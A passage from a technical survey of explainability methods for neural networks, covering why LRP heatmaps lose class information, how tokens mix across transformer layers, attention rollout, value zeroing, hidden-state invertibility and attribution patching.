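| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) | 0.0024 |

Multiplying the vector $(1, -1)$ by this matrix gives $(0.3, -0.3)$, so each layer reduces the difference between the two maps to 30% of its previous size. After $k$ layers, the difference is $0.3^k$ times its original size, and both maps approach $(4/7, 3/7)$ as $k$ grows.

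The weights of late layers lose their influence in the same way. If the layer nearest the output sent all its relevance to the first neuron instead of the second, the other four layers would reduce the effect on the map to $0.3^4$, or 0.0081. The same change in the layer nearest the input would turn the map from (0, 1) into (1, 0).

A residual connection slows this shrinkage. If half of each neuron's relevance takes the direct path, each layer reduces the difference to 65% of its previous value instead of 30%. The difference is still 0.12 after five layers, but only 0.006 after twelve.

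Sixt and colleagues proved a general version for layers with different matrices. Let $A_1, A_2, \dots$ be non-negative matrices of bounded size that approach a limit. If no column of the limit is zero and no two of its columns are orthogonal, the product converges to a matrix of rank one:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i = c\,\gamma^{T}.$$

Every column of a rank-one matrix is a multiple of the same vector $c$. Multiplying the matrix by any starting vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^T v)$, which is $c$ times a single number. The class and the late layers can therefore change the strength of the heatmap or reverse its sign, but not change its pattern. Software usually rescales heatmaps for display, which hides changes in strength.

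The proof has a geometric interpretation. The columns of the first matrix are arrows with no negative entries, and together they span a cone. Multiplying by the next matrix replaces each arrow with a weighted sum of the old ones, with no negative weights. The new arrows must therefore lie inside the old cone, so the widest angle between them cannot grow, and under the theorem's conditions it shrinks to zero.

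The excluded cases matter in practice. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal if they have no non-zero entry in common, which means that the two neurons pass relevance to entirely different inputs. Neurons at distant positions in a convolutional layer typically do this. A 1×1 convolution doesn't connect different positions, so the pattern converges separately at each position, while the relative strength of the positions can still vary. Larger filters overlap, so they also mix neighbouring positions, but more slowly than dense layers, in which every neuron connects to every input.

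The theorem describes an infinite product, so it doesn't show how much information remains after 16 layers. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with layer sizes like those of VGG-16, treating each filter as a 1×1 convolution. The products of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications their columns pointed in the same direction up to rounding error. Setting half the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly.

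### Convergence in trained networks

The researchers then tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network on 200 images each. In the random-logit test, they compared the heatmap for the correct class with one for a randomly chosen class. The structural similarity of the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example, the z+ rule produced almost indistinguishable maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16.

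A second test, called cosine similarity convergence (CSC), shows at which layers the information disappears. It replaces the relevance at a late layer with two different random vectors, sends both backwards through the network, and measures the cosine similarity between the results at each layer. A similarity of 1 means that the two vectors have become positive multiples of each other.

The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every tested method that modifies backpropagation, except DeepLIFT and LRP with the basic rule. The z+ rule was among the fastest to converge, and its median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. The αβ rule with $\alpha = 2$ also converged. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, it converged less strongly on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and its heatmaps were noisier.

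In convolutional layers, the researchers computed the similarity separately at each position, so a value of 0.99 means that the pattern across feature maps was nearly the same at a typical position. One starting vector could still have given more relevance to the left of the image and the other to the right. The random-logit test compares entire heatmaps, and it provides the evidence that the z+ rule loses this regional information too.

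Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because the usual test images contain only one class of object. The problem may not matter much in some applications, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, which may contain local signs of the disease without evidence for a competing class.

### Why gradients and DeepLIFT do not converge in this way

The plain gradient is also a product of matrices, but their entries can be negative, so the columns aren't confined to a cone. LRP's basic rule also allows negative entries. Suppose one neuron receives contributions of 3 and −1 from two neurons in the layer before, and another receives −1 and 3. The basic rule divides each contribution by their sum, 2, so the columns of the matrix are $(1.5, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 1.5)$. If every layer has this matrix, the difference between the maps for two classes doubles at each layer and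 is 32 times as large after five layers. The late layers keep their influence, but small differences grow along with large ones, which makes such heatmaps noisy.

DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those on a reference input, keeps separate totals of positive and negative relevance. In a linear layer, the positive total of a neuron whose activation increased is

$$r^{+}_{l} = (W^{+})^{T} r^{+}_{l+1} + (W^{-})^{T} r^{-}_{l+1},$$

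where $W^+$ and $W^-$ contain the positive and negative weights. Negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive, so the two totals constantly influence each other.

To test whether this exchange prevents convergence, Sixt and colleagues removed it, so that relevance passed only through weights of its own sign. This version of DeepLIFT converged about as fast as the z+ rule. Since they changed only one part of the method, the result is good evidence that the interaction between positive and negative relevance preserves the late layers' influence.

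### Composite rules

By 2019, many users of LRP had begun applying different rules to different layers. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer et al., 2019) describes the usual combination. The dense layers near the output use the basic rule or the ε rule, which adds a small constant to the denominator. The convolutional layers use the αβ rule, and the first layer often uses a flat rule that divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs. *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* (2025) still uses the ε rule for linear layers and the z+ rule for convolutional ones.

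Kohlbrenner and colleagues calculated a score by dividing the share of positive relevance inside a box around the object by the box's share of the image. Spreading relevance evenly gives a score of 1.

| Rules | Pascal VOC images, CaffeNet | ImageNet images, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule in the first layer | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| Basic rule in all layers | 2.13 | 1.35 |
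| z+ rule in all layers | 1.49 | 1.61 |

Pascal VOC images can contain several classes of object, while the ImageNet images in this test had one labelled class each. The z+ rule beat the basic rule on ImageNet but did worst on Pascal VOC, as one would expect if it highlights every object regardless of class. But the networks also differed. VGG-16 is deeper, which makes the basic rule's maps noisier and probably explains part of the reversal.

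Composite rules restore some dependence on the class, but Sixt and colleagues found that they only delay the convergence. In VGG-16, relevance vectors stay distinct through the dense layers and then converge in the convolutional ones. When the researchers randomised the network's weights, the composite heatmaps changed mainly in how strongly they highlighted whole regions. The late layers could not change which details the map highlighted within a region.

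ResNet-50 has only one dense layer, so most of its late layers are convolutional. The last of these work on a 7×7 grid, where a few 3×3 filters are enough to mix information from the entire image. Composite rules did not prevent convergence across the whole heatmap in this network.

### Subtracting the other classes

Another remedy is to compare the chosen class with its competitors. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) found that LRP heatmaps for AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet showed the same foreground objects regardless of the class being explained. Contrastive LRP computes one map for the chosen class and one for all the others, scales both to the same total, subtracts the second from the first, and keeps the positive values. In one form, described in *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), the second map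 starts from the chosen class's score, divided equally among the other classes.

In the two-neuron example, subtracting the "dog" map from the "cat" map after five layers leaves $(0.0024, -0.0024)$. After rescaling for display, the result highlights only the first neuron for "cat" and only the second for "dog". The heatmaps look completely different, but they are based on 0.24% of the relevance, and the layers in between still treated both classes almost identically. Sixt and colleagues conclude that subtraction makes the maps more sensitive to the class without solving the underlying problem.

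Contrastive excitation backpropagation makes the comparison earlier, in the final dense layer. It subtracts a second matrix, computed from that layer's negated weights, and then applies the z+ rule as usual. This introduces negative relevance only in that layer. Sixt and colleagues expect the maps to become insensitive to the class again in a network with more dense layers.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* adds a competition between labels to LRP. A pixel keeps its positive score for a class only if no other class gives that pixel a higher one. This would not help with fully converged maps. If all the maps have the same pattern, the class with the strongest map wins every pixel, so its heatmap is unchanged and the other classes' heatmaps are blank.

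A more direct remedy would be to pass on more negative relevance in every layer, as DeepLIFT does, but the same negative terms cause the noise that the z+ rule was meant to remove. The results for $\alpha = 5$ suggest that adjusting a single weight exchanges one problem for the other.

### Why LRP still scores well on image grids

Rao and colleagues tested LRP on grids of four photos and found that it placed most of its positive relevance on the correct photo, whether they measured it at the input or at a late layer. If LRP's heatmaps had the same pattern for all four classes, the correct photo's share would average exactly 25%, because the four photos' shares sum to 100%. The actual share was much higher, so the late layers must have influenced the heatmaps.

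In the grid study, Rao and colleagues applied the ε rule to the dense layers, a special rule for pixels to the first convolutional layer, and the z+ rule to all other convolutional layers. The network in their test classifies each position of the final feature map separately and then averages the results, so the dense layers can assign positive relevance to positions that support the class and negative relevance to those that count against it.

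Suppose that, for the class "dog", the dense layers assign total relevance of 8, 1, −3 and −2 to the parts of the feature map for the four photos. The dog photo has 8 of the 9 units of positive relevance, so its score is 0.89. The z+ rule then distributes each total among the pixels without changing its sign. If little relevance crosses the borders between photos, the score at the input is also about 0.89, regardless of the convolutional layers' weights.

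The pattern of relevance within a photo can stay the same for every class. Suppose 60% of the relevance in the dog photo goes to the muzzle and 40% to the ears. If the total for "dog" is 8, the muzzle and ears receive 4.8 and 3.2. For "cat", the same photo might have a total of −2, so they would receive −1.2 and −0.8. The grid test would show the change of sign between the two classes, but not that relevance is divided between the parts of the dog in the same proportions for both.

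Rao and colleagues reached a similar explanation by varying $\gamma$ in the convolutional layers. Localisation was poor for values up to 0.01, especially at the input, but good at every depth for higher values, including the extreme case, the z+ rule. They concluded that suppressing negative contributions preserves the signs assigned at the final layer, so the input heatmap largely keeps that layer's localisation.

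Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied the flat rule to all convolutional and pooling layers of VGG-16, so the learned weights of these layers played no part in dividing up the relevance. The resulting maps were very coarse but still distinguished a tiger cat from a Bernese mountain dog in the same photo. The dense layers alone were therefore enough to make the maps for the two classes differ by region.

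The results for residual networks are harder to reconcile. LRP also localised well on ResNet152, but composite rules converged across the whole image on ResNet-50. Image size may explain the difference. A grid is twice as wide as a single photo, so its final feature map has 14×14 positions instead of 7×7. The last few filters then mix positions within a photo more than positions across photos, which would preserve the contrast that the grid test measures.

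LRP's high grid scores therefore don't rule out a loss of late-layer information. They show that the heatmap identifies the right region, but not that its finer details explain the choice of class. Rao and colleagues also caution that two networks that compute the same function can receive different z+ heatmaps, and that one can construct a network in which pixels with no influence on the output receive high scores.

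### LRP for transformers

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) adapted LRP to transformers in *AttnLRP*. In language models, their method uses the ε rule for all linear layers, so negative contributions remain. Activation functions and the division in normalisation layers pass relevance back unchanged. Where an attention head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, each factor receives half the relevance, because giving both the full amount would double the total.

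The softmax that produces the attention proportions has a rule of its own:

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i\sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is an input to the softmax and $s_i$ the resulting proportion. This rule lets a constant term absorb part of the relevance. When the researchers instead forced the softmax to conserve all of it, scores for a question about Mount Everest reached about $10^{15}$, compared with at most 4 under their own rule. An older method, CP-LRP, avoids this by treating the proportions as constants, but then tokens receive no credit for determining where attention goes.

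The rank-one theorem does not apply to AttnLRP in language models, because the shares can be negative. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) expresses an efficient version of AttnLRP as the input multiplied by a modified gradient. In this respect, AttnLRP is closer to gradient × input than to the z+ rule. Achtibat and colleagues saw little visible noise in language models, so they did not need to suppress negative contributions there.

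The ε rule produced noisy heatmaps for vision transformers, so Achtibat and colleagues used the γ rule instead in the convolutional and feedforward layers. Like Miglani and colleagues, they tested faithfulness by removing pixels or tokens from most to least relevant and in the reverse order. Each score below is the area between the two output curves, and higher is better.

| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia |
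|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP, ε rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, γ rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On the vision transformer, switching CP-LRP from the ε rule to the γ rule accounts for almost all of the improvement. The best heatmaps therefore depend on weakening negative contributions, which causes convergence when taken to the extreme. The right value of γ varies with the model and dataset, so users have to tune it.

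Attention could make convergence more damaging than it is in a convolutional network. Distant positions in a convolutional layer share no inputs, which helps preserve differences between regions, whereas attention can connect all image patches in every layer. Residual connections have the opposite effect. In the grid experiment by Wróbel and colleagues, AttnLRP scored above chance on all four vision transformers, so its maps had not lost all information about the class. As with convolutional networks, these scores don't show whether the maps' details within each photo depend on the late layers. Measuring cosine similarity convergence at different values of $\gamma$ would test this directly.

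Later work on LRP for transformers addresses other weaknesses. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the MLP blocks. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds relevance for token positions. Keeping negative contributions also doesn't guarantee faithful scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) reports that LRP can disagree with the measured effect of removing a token.

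## Token mixing: when a position no longer stands for its input word

Saturation, noise and convergence make attribution scores inaccurate. In a transformer, even an accurate score can mislead if a reader assigns it to the wrong word. Every attention block adds information from other positions to the residual stream, so in "the river bank", the vector at "bank" soon contains information about "river" as well. If that position gets a high score at layer 10, the output depends on the vector there, but the part that mattered may have come from "river".

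### A two-token example

Suppose a text has two tokens and, in each layer, each position keeps 0.8 of its own vector and takes 0.2 from the other. After one layer, position 1 contains 0.8 of word 1 and 0.2 of word 2. In the second layer, it keeps 0.8 of this mixture and takes 0.2 from position 2, which by now contains 0.2 of word 1. Its share of word 1 is then

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

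After $k$ layers the share is $(1 + 0.6^k)/2$, which is about 0.52 after six layers. No single layer changes a position much, but by then position 1 contains almost as much of word 2 as of its own word.

Now suppose the output equals the content of position 1 after the sixth layer. The gradient at each position depends on the reading layer:

| Reading layer | Score of position 1 | Score of position 2 |
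|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| After layer 3 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| After layer 6 | 1 | 0 |

This network is linear, so every score is exact for the vector it belongs to, but only the scores at the input apply to the words. A reader who treated the last row as word scores would conclude that word 2 had no influence, although it supplied almost half the output.

### Mixing and recovery in BERT

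Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured mixing in BERT-base, which has 12 layers and lets every position draw on all the others. Their method, hidden token attribution, takes the gradient of an internal vector instead of the model's output. The contribution of input token $x_i$ to the vector $e_j^l$ at position $j$ after layer $l$ is

$$c_{i,j}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l/\partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l/\partial x_k \rVert},$$

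where the double bars stand for the overall size of the gradient. The contributions of all tokens to one vector add up to 1. The researchers applied this to 408 examples with an average length of 58 tokens.

| After layer | Median contribution of a position's own token | Positions where another token contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Most of the context came from nearby words. The closest neighbours contributed the most at every depth, but distant tokens gained influence in later layers.

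The researchers also tested token identifiability, which is whether the original token can be recovered from the vector at its position. They trained a linear map from hidden vectors back to input vectors, then chose the most similar input token from the same sentence. This identified 93% of tokens at the last layer. Without the map, hidden vectors stayed close to their own input vectors only up to about layer 4. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens when applied to layers 11 and 12. Together, these results show that the network keeps the information but changes how it encodes it.

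In the last layer, another token contributed more than the position's own token at 30% of positions, yet the map failed at only 7%. It must therefore have recovered many tokens that were no longer the largest contributor to their own position. The two-token example shows how this is possible. After six layers, position 1 contains $0.523a + 0.477b$, where the words $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1. The four possible texts give four different values (0, 0.477, 0.523 and 1), so someone who knows the formula can recover both words from position 1 alone. Recovery only requires that different inputs give different values, however close those values are. The test on BERT was also fairly easy, because the map had to pick the right token from one sentence and not from the whole vocabulary.

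Hidden token attribution is a gradient method, so saturation can affect it, and a contribution of 10.7% does not mean that 10.7% of the vector's content comes from that word. The percentage also depends on the length of the text. In a text of 58 tokens, a token whose gradient is seven times as large as each of the others contributes 7/64, or 11%. BERT's final vectors may therefore respond much more to their own word than to any other single word, even though the other words combined have more influence.

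### Counting the residual connection

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured mixing without gradients and found much less of it in each layer. For a given input, attention and the residual connection produce a sum of vectors from different positions, and normalisation rescales every term by the same factors. The researchers could therefore split the result exactly into a part from the position itself and a part from the context. Their mixing ratio is

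$$r = \frac{\lVert\text{context part}\rVert}{\lVert\text{context part}\rVert + \lVert\text{own part}\rVert}.$$

If the context part has length 2 and the own part has length 8, the ratio is 20%. The table shows the average ratio for 992 Wikipedia excerpts, depending on what the calculation includes. RoBERTa is a later model of the same type.

| Included in the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
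|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and the vectors they multiply | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with half the total assigned to the residual connection | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Actual vectors from attention and the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, after normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The vector that passes through the residual connection is much larger than the one the attention heads add. Attention weights alone are therefore misleading, because they suggest that each layer replaces almost all of a position's content.

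A mixing ratio of 18.8% per layer still allows heavy mixing over the whole network. If a position kept 81.2% of its content in each of 12 layers and regained none of what it lost, it would end up with $0.812^{12}$, or 8%, of its original content, close to the 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues found. The two studies' results differ more at the first layer, where a position's share of its own content would be about 81% by the mixing ratio and 31% by hidden token attribution. One reason is that Kobayashi and colleagues add up the context vectors before measuring their length, so opposing contributions cancel, whereas hidden token attribution measures the size of each token's gradient separately and adds up the sizes. The gradient also includes the MLP block and changes in the attention weights, which the mixing ratio leaves out.

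*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects that the mixing ratio counts everything in the residual connection as the position's own content, even though earlier layers have already added context to it. This is a good reason not to use the ratio to measure how much of the original word remains, but the objection doesn't apply when the ratio is used only to describe one layer.

The MLP block cannot move information between positions, but it can change the proportions of the mix within each position. For example, if a vector mixes "soap" and "opera", a neuron may respond to one and ignore the other. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) reports such changes in BERT, GPT-2 and OPT. MLP blocks often strengthened links between pieces of the same word or between words that form a compound.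 The surrounding residual connections and normalisation partly cancelled these effects.

### Attention rollout

To trace mixing over several layers, researchers have to combine the measurements from each layer. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, does this by multiplying matrices. Let $A^{(l)}$ contain the attention weights of layer $l$, averaged over its heads, and let $I$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every position unchanged. The rollout is

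$$P = R^{(L)} \cdots R^{(2)} R^{(1)}, \qquad R^{(l)} = \tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 A^{(l)}.$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $P$ is the estimated share of input token $j$ in position $i$ after the last layer. The two-token example is a rollout in which each position gives an attention weight of 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other.

Rollout assumes that attention weights measure how much content moves between positions, and that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. The 2021 mixing ratios contradict both assumptions for BERT. Rollout also omits the MLP block. Because its scores are never negative, it cannot represent one contribution cancelling another.

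These assumptions matter more as the network gets deeper. Most current language models are decoders, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The first position therefore takes in nothing from the others, while every other position takes in some of the first token at each layer. Suppose position 2 in the two-token example keeps 0.8 of its content per layer and takes 0.2 from position 1. Word 2's share of its own position falls to 0.26 after 6 layers and 0.07 after 12, and word 1 makes up the rest.

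*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved a general version for decoders without residual connections. If the weights stay within certain bounds, the first token's share of every position approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. A smaller attention window slows this but does not prevent it. Real language models with many layers don't depend almost entirely on their first token, so this type of rollout cannot describe them accurately.

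Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replaced the fixed half with a separate weight $\lambda_l$ for each layer, which they estimated from the model's forward pass:

$$R^{(l)} = (1-\lambda_l)\,I + \lambda_l A^{(l)}.$$

The first token provably takes over completely only if the sum of all $\lambda_l$ grows without limit. For example, if position 2 took 0.2 from position 1 in the first layer, 0.1 in the second, 0.05 in the third and so on, the share from its own input word would settle at about 0.65.

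The researchers compared the rollouts with each input position's influence on the output, measured with gradients and by blanking out tokens. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between the rollout and the measured influence fell from 0.62 when the rollout left out residual connections to 0.09 when it used the estimated weights. Giving the residual connections a fixed weight of one half did about as badly as leaving them out. In the new rollouts, the first and last parts of the text usually had more influence than the middle, as in the measurements.

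This is strong evidence that the fixed half caused much of rollout's error in decoders. However, Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged over many texts to find which positions matter in general, so their results don't show that the improved rollout can identify the decisive word in a particular prompt. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) makes the more basic objection that attention-based methods show how information moves inside the model but not how much a token affects the prediction.

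### Value zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* instead proposes an intervention called value zeroing. An attention head computes weights from query and key vectors, then uses them to form a weighted sum of value vectors. Value zeroing sets one token's value vectors to zero in all heads of a layer and leaves the attention weights unchanged. It then recomputes the layer's output, including the residual connection, normalisation and MLP block, and measures the angle between the old and new vectors at each position. A large change at position $i$ means that the layer's output there depends heavily on the zeroed token's value vectors.

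The paper tested the method on sentences such as "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", where BERT has to choose between "do" and "does" to agree with the decisive word, "pictures". In each layer, the researchers measured how much of the score at the blank fell on the decisive word. They also tested how well a simple classifier could tell from the vector at the blank whether that word was singular or plural. Across layers, the two measurements had a rank correlation of 0.65 for value zeroing and −0.96 for gradient × input.

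The paper concludes that gradient methods are unreliable for studying individual layers, but mixing offers another explanation for the negative correlation. A gradient at a middle layer reflects only how the remaining layers use the vector at a position. Once the blank's vector contains the grammatical number of "pictures", later layers no longer need the vector at "pictures", and its score falls. The gradient can therefore be right about that vector but misleading about the word.

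Value zeroing keeps the attention weights fixed, so it misses cases where a token matters by directing attention elsewhere. It also measures a change in a vector, and later layers may not use that change. To score input words over the whole network, the researchers had to combine the layers with rollout. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with −0.10 for a rollout of raw attention weights. Value zeroing was the best method in this test, but the correlation was still weak.

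*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) applied value zeroing to short biographies with several words indicating the person's gender, such as "actor" and "he". The models had to predict the last pronoun. BERT drew mainly on the first of these words and GPT-2, a decoder, on the last. The researchers then replaced the value vectors at one position with those from a version of the text with all the gendered words reversed. The effects on the prediction followed the same pattern, whereas attention rollout showed no clear pattern.

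The two tests identify the same position as the one each model uses, but not necessarily the same word. By a middle layer of GPT-2, the position of the last "he" may have collected gender information from the name at the start of the text. The replacement vectors came from a text in which the earlier words had changed too, so the experiment cannot separate the contribution of "he" from that of the information its position had collected from those words. Changing only "he" in the input would separate them.

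### How decoders gather words and names

In decoders, much of the early mixing joins pieces of words. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted layers, swapped neighbouring ones and examined internal vectors in five model families with up to 6.9 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Based on the results, they proposed that processing passes through four stages.

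| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention focuses on nearby tokens, and deleting the first layer ruins the predictions |
| Feature engineering | Build up features such as a word's meaning in context | Classifiers read such meanings best from the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn these features into candidates for the next token | From about the midpoint, intermediate predictions become more certain |
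| Residual sharpening | Suppress unsuitable candidates | Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens become common near the end |

The stages are a hypothesis, and the boundaries between them are gradual, but they suggest that what a position stands for changes with depth. It first stands for a piece of text, then for a word or name in context, and finally for a prediction of the next token.

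Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tracked the first of these changes in Llama 2 7B in *From Tokens to Words*. They split words that normally form a single token, such as "cats", into pieces such as "ca" and "ts". At layer 15 of 32, the vector at the last piece was closest to the whole word's input vector in more than 80% of cases. This share fell in later layers, possibly because the model had begun to represent the next token instead.

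For words that the model always splits, the researchers inserted only the vector from the last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the whole word in 64% of cases. For about 23% of these words, it failed with vectors from every layer. The attention patterns fit this account, since the last piece of a split word drew heavily on the earlier pieces in the first two layers and much less afterwards.

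As a representation of the whole word forms, the word's last token becomes harder to decode from the hidden vector at its position. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers to identify the current and previous tokens from a hidden vector in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", accuracy for both "Wars" and "Star" dropped sharply in the early layers. Other positions showed no such drop. The pattern was the same for words made of several tokens.

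Differences in task and training may explain why this result seems to conflict with the 93% recovery rate in BERT. Feucht and colleagues asked the classifier to choose from the full vocabulary of at least 32,000 tokens, while the BERT classifier chose from the tokens in one sentence. BERT was also trained to reproduce some of its input tokens, whereas a decoder is trained to predict the next token.

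Information about a name tends to collect at its last token. Feucht and colleagues cite earlier work that located information about "The Space Needle" mainly at the final piece, "le". A decoder cannot gather this information at "Space", because it has not yet read the next word, which could equally be "Jam". At a middle layer, the vector at "le" represents the whole landmark, so a large activation patching effect there does not mean that the letters "le" mattered more than "Space".

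### Do hidden states still contain the input?

*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) found that the effect of small token changes generally grew from layer to layer, and concluded that the input vectors become less relevant to the last hidden states. Other recent work shows that hidden states still contain information about the input, even where a simple classifier can no longer recover it.

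*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same final vector in a decoder. For a fixed pair of prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is an analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of falling in. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. It also proves that ordinary gradient descent does not move the weights into that set.

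Nikolaou and colleagues then compared the final vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the prompt one token at a time, starting with the first, by trying tokens at each position until the hidden vector matches. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2 Small. However, SIPIT needs the hidden vectors at every position. Their proof implies that the last vector alone determines the prompt, but they leave open how to recover it efficiently.

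*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search on GPT-2's last layer and fully recovered up to 97.5% of 10-token prompts, depending on how many candidate tokens the search checked. Most failures involved common function words, whose input vectors have many close neighbours. SIPIT was faster and made no errors on the same kind of prompts, so the failures came from the search and not from missing information.

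Rounding can destroy the information. In the two-token example, the texts (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 0.523 and 0.477, which both round to 0.5. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no identical vectors in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations stored in 8 bits. With 4 bits, a modest number of prompts shared a vector, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no identical vectors in models with 4-bit weights, but activations can still take many different values when only the weights are rounded. von Strauss also found that the most similar prompts became harder to tell apart as texts grew longer.

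Recovering words from a hidden vector shows what an attacker could learn from it, but is of limited use for attribution because the vector can contain information that doesn't affect the output. For example, if the rest of the two-token network rounded position 1 to one decimal place, swapping the words in (1, 0) would not change the prediction. Their order could still be recovered from the unrounded number, but this wouldn't show which words the model used.

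### Which attributions mixing affects

Brunner and colleagues name three common practices that wrongly assume a position still represents its original word. Researchers draw attention weights at a middle layer as links between words, add up the attention a position receives over several layers, and test hidden vectors for properties of a word without checking how much information about that word the vectors still contain.

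Gradients that run all the way back to the input avoid this problem because the chain rule follows every route between positions. For an output $y$ and vectors $h_j$ at a middle layer,

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

In the two-token example, the scores after layer 3 are 0.608 for position 1 and 0.392 for position 2. At that point, position 1 contains 0.608 of word 1, and position 2 contains 0.392 of it. The score of word 1 is therefore $0.608 \times 0.608 + 0.392 \times 0.392 = 0.523$, which matches the gradient at the input. A method can convert correct scores at a middle layer into word scores by also tracing what each position contains. An attribution graph does this when its paths reach the input tokens.

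| Attribution | What it describes | Can it be read as a score for input words? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, integrated gradients or LRP at the input | Input tokens | Yes, mixing does not affect this |
| Replacing or removing a word in the prompt | Input tokens | Yes |
| Gradient × activation at a middle layer | Vectors at that layer | Only after tracing them back to the input |
| Activation patching at a middle layer | Vectors at that layer | No, the vector may contain several words |
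| Attention weights or value zeroing at one layer | Movement between positions in that layer | No, except in the first layer |
| Attention rollout | Estimated shares of input tokens | Only if its assumptions about each layer hold |

Attribution scores at the input are the most susceptible to saturation and noise, while scores at a late layer are assigned to positions that may hold information from much of the surrounding text.

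## Estimating the effect of internal components with one gradient

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, so testing every component of a large model is slow. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed estimating all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster for testing every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The estimated effects are accurate only if the output changes roughly linearly with each activation.

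### The linear estimate and its error

Let $M(a)$ be the output, such as a logit, as a function of one component's activation $a$, with the rest of the input fixed. Patching changes $a$ by $\delta$, the difference between its values on the two prompts. The true effect and the estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use Taylor's theorem to write the error as

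$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes with the activation. The remainder $\Phi$ has magnitude at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$, where $L$ is an upper bound on how fast $H$ changes between the two activations.

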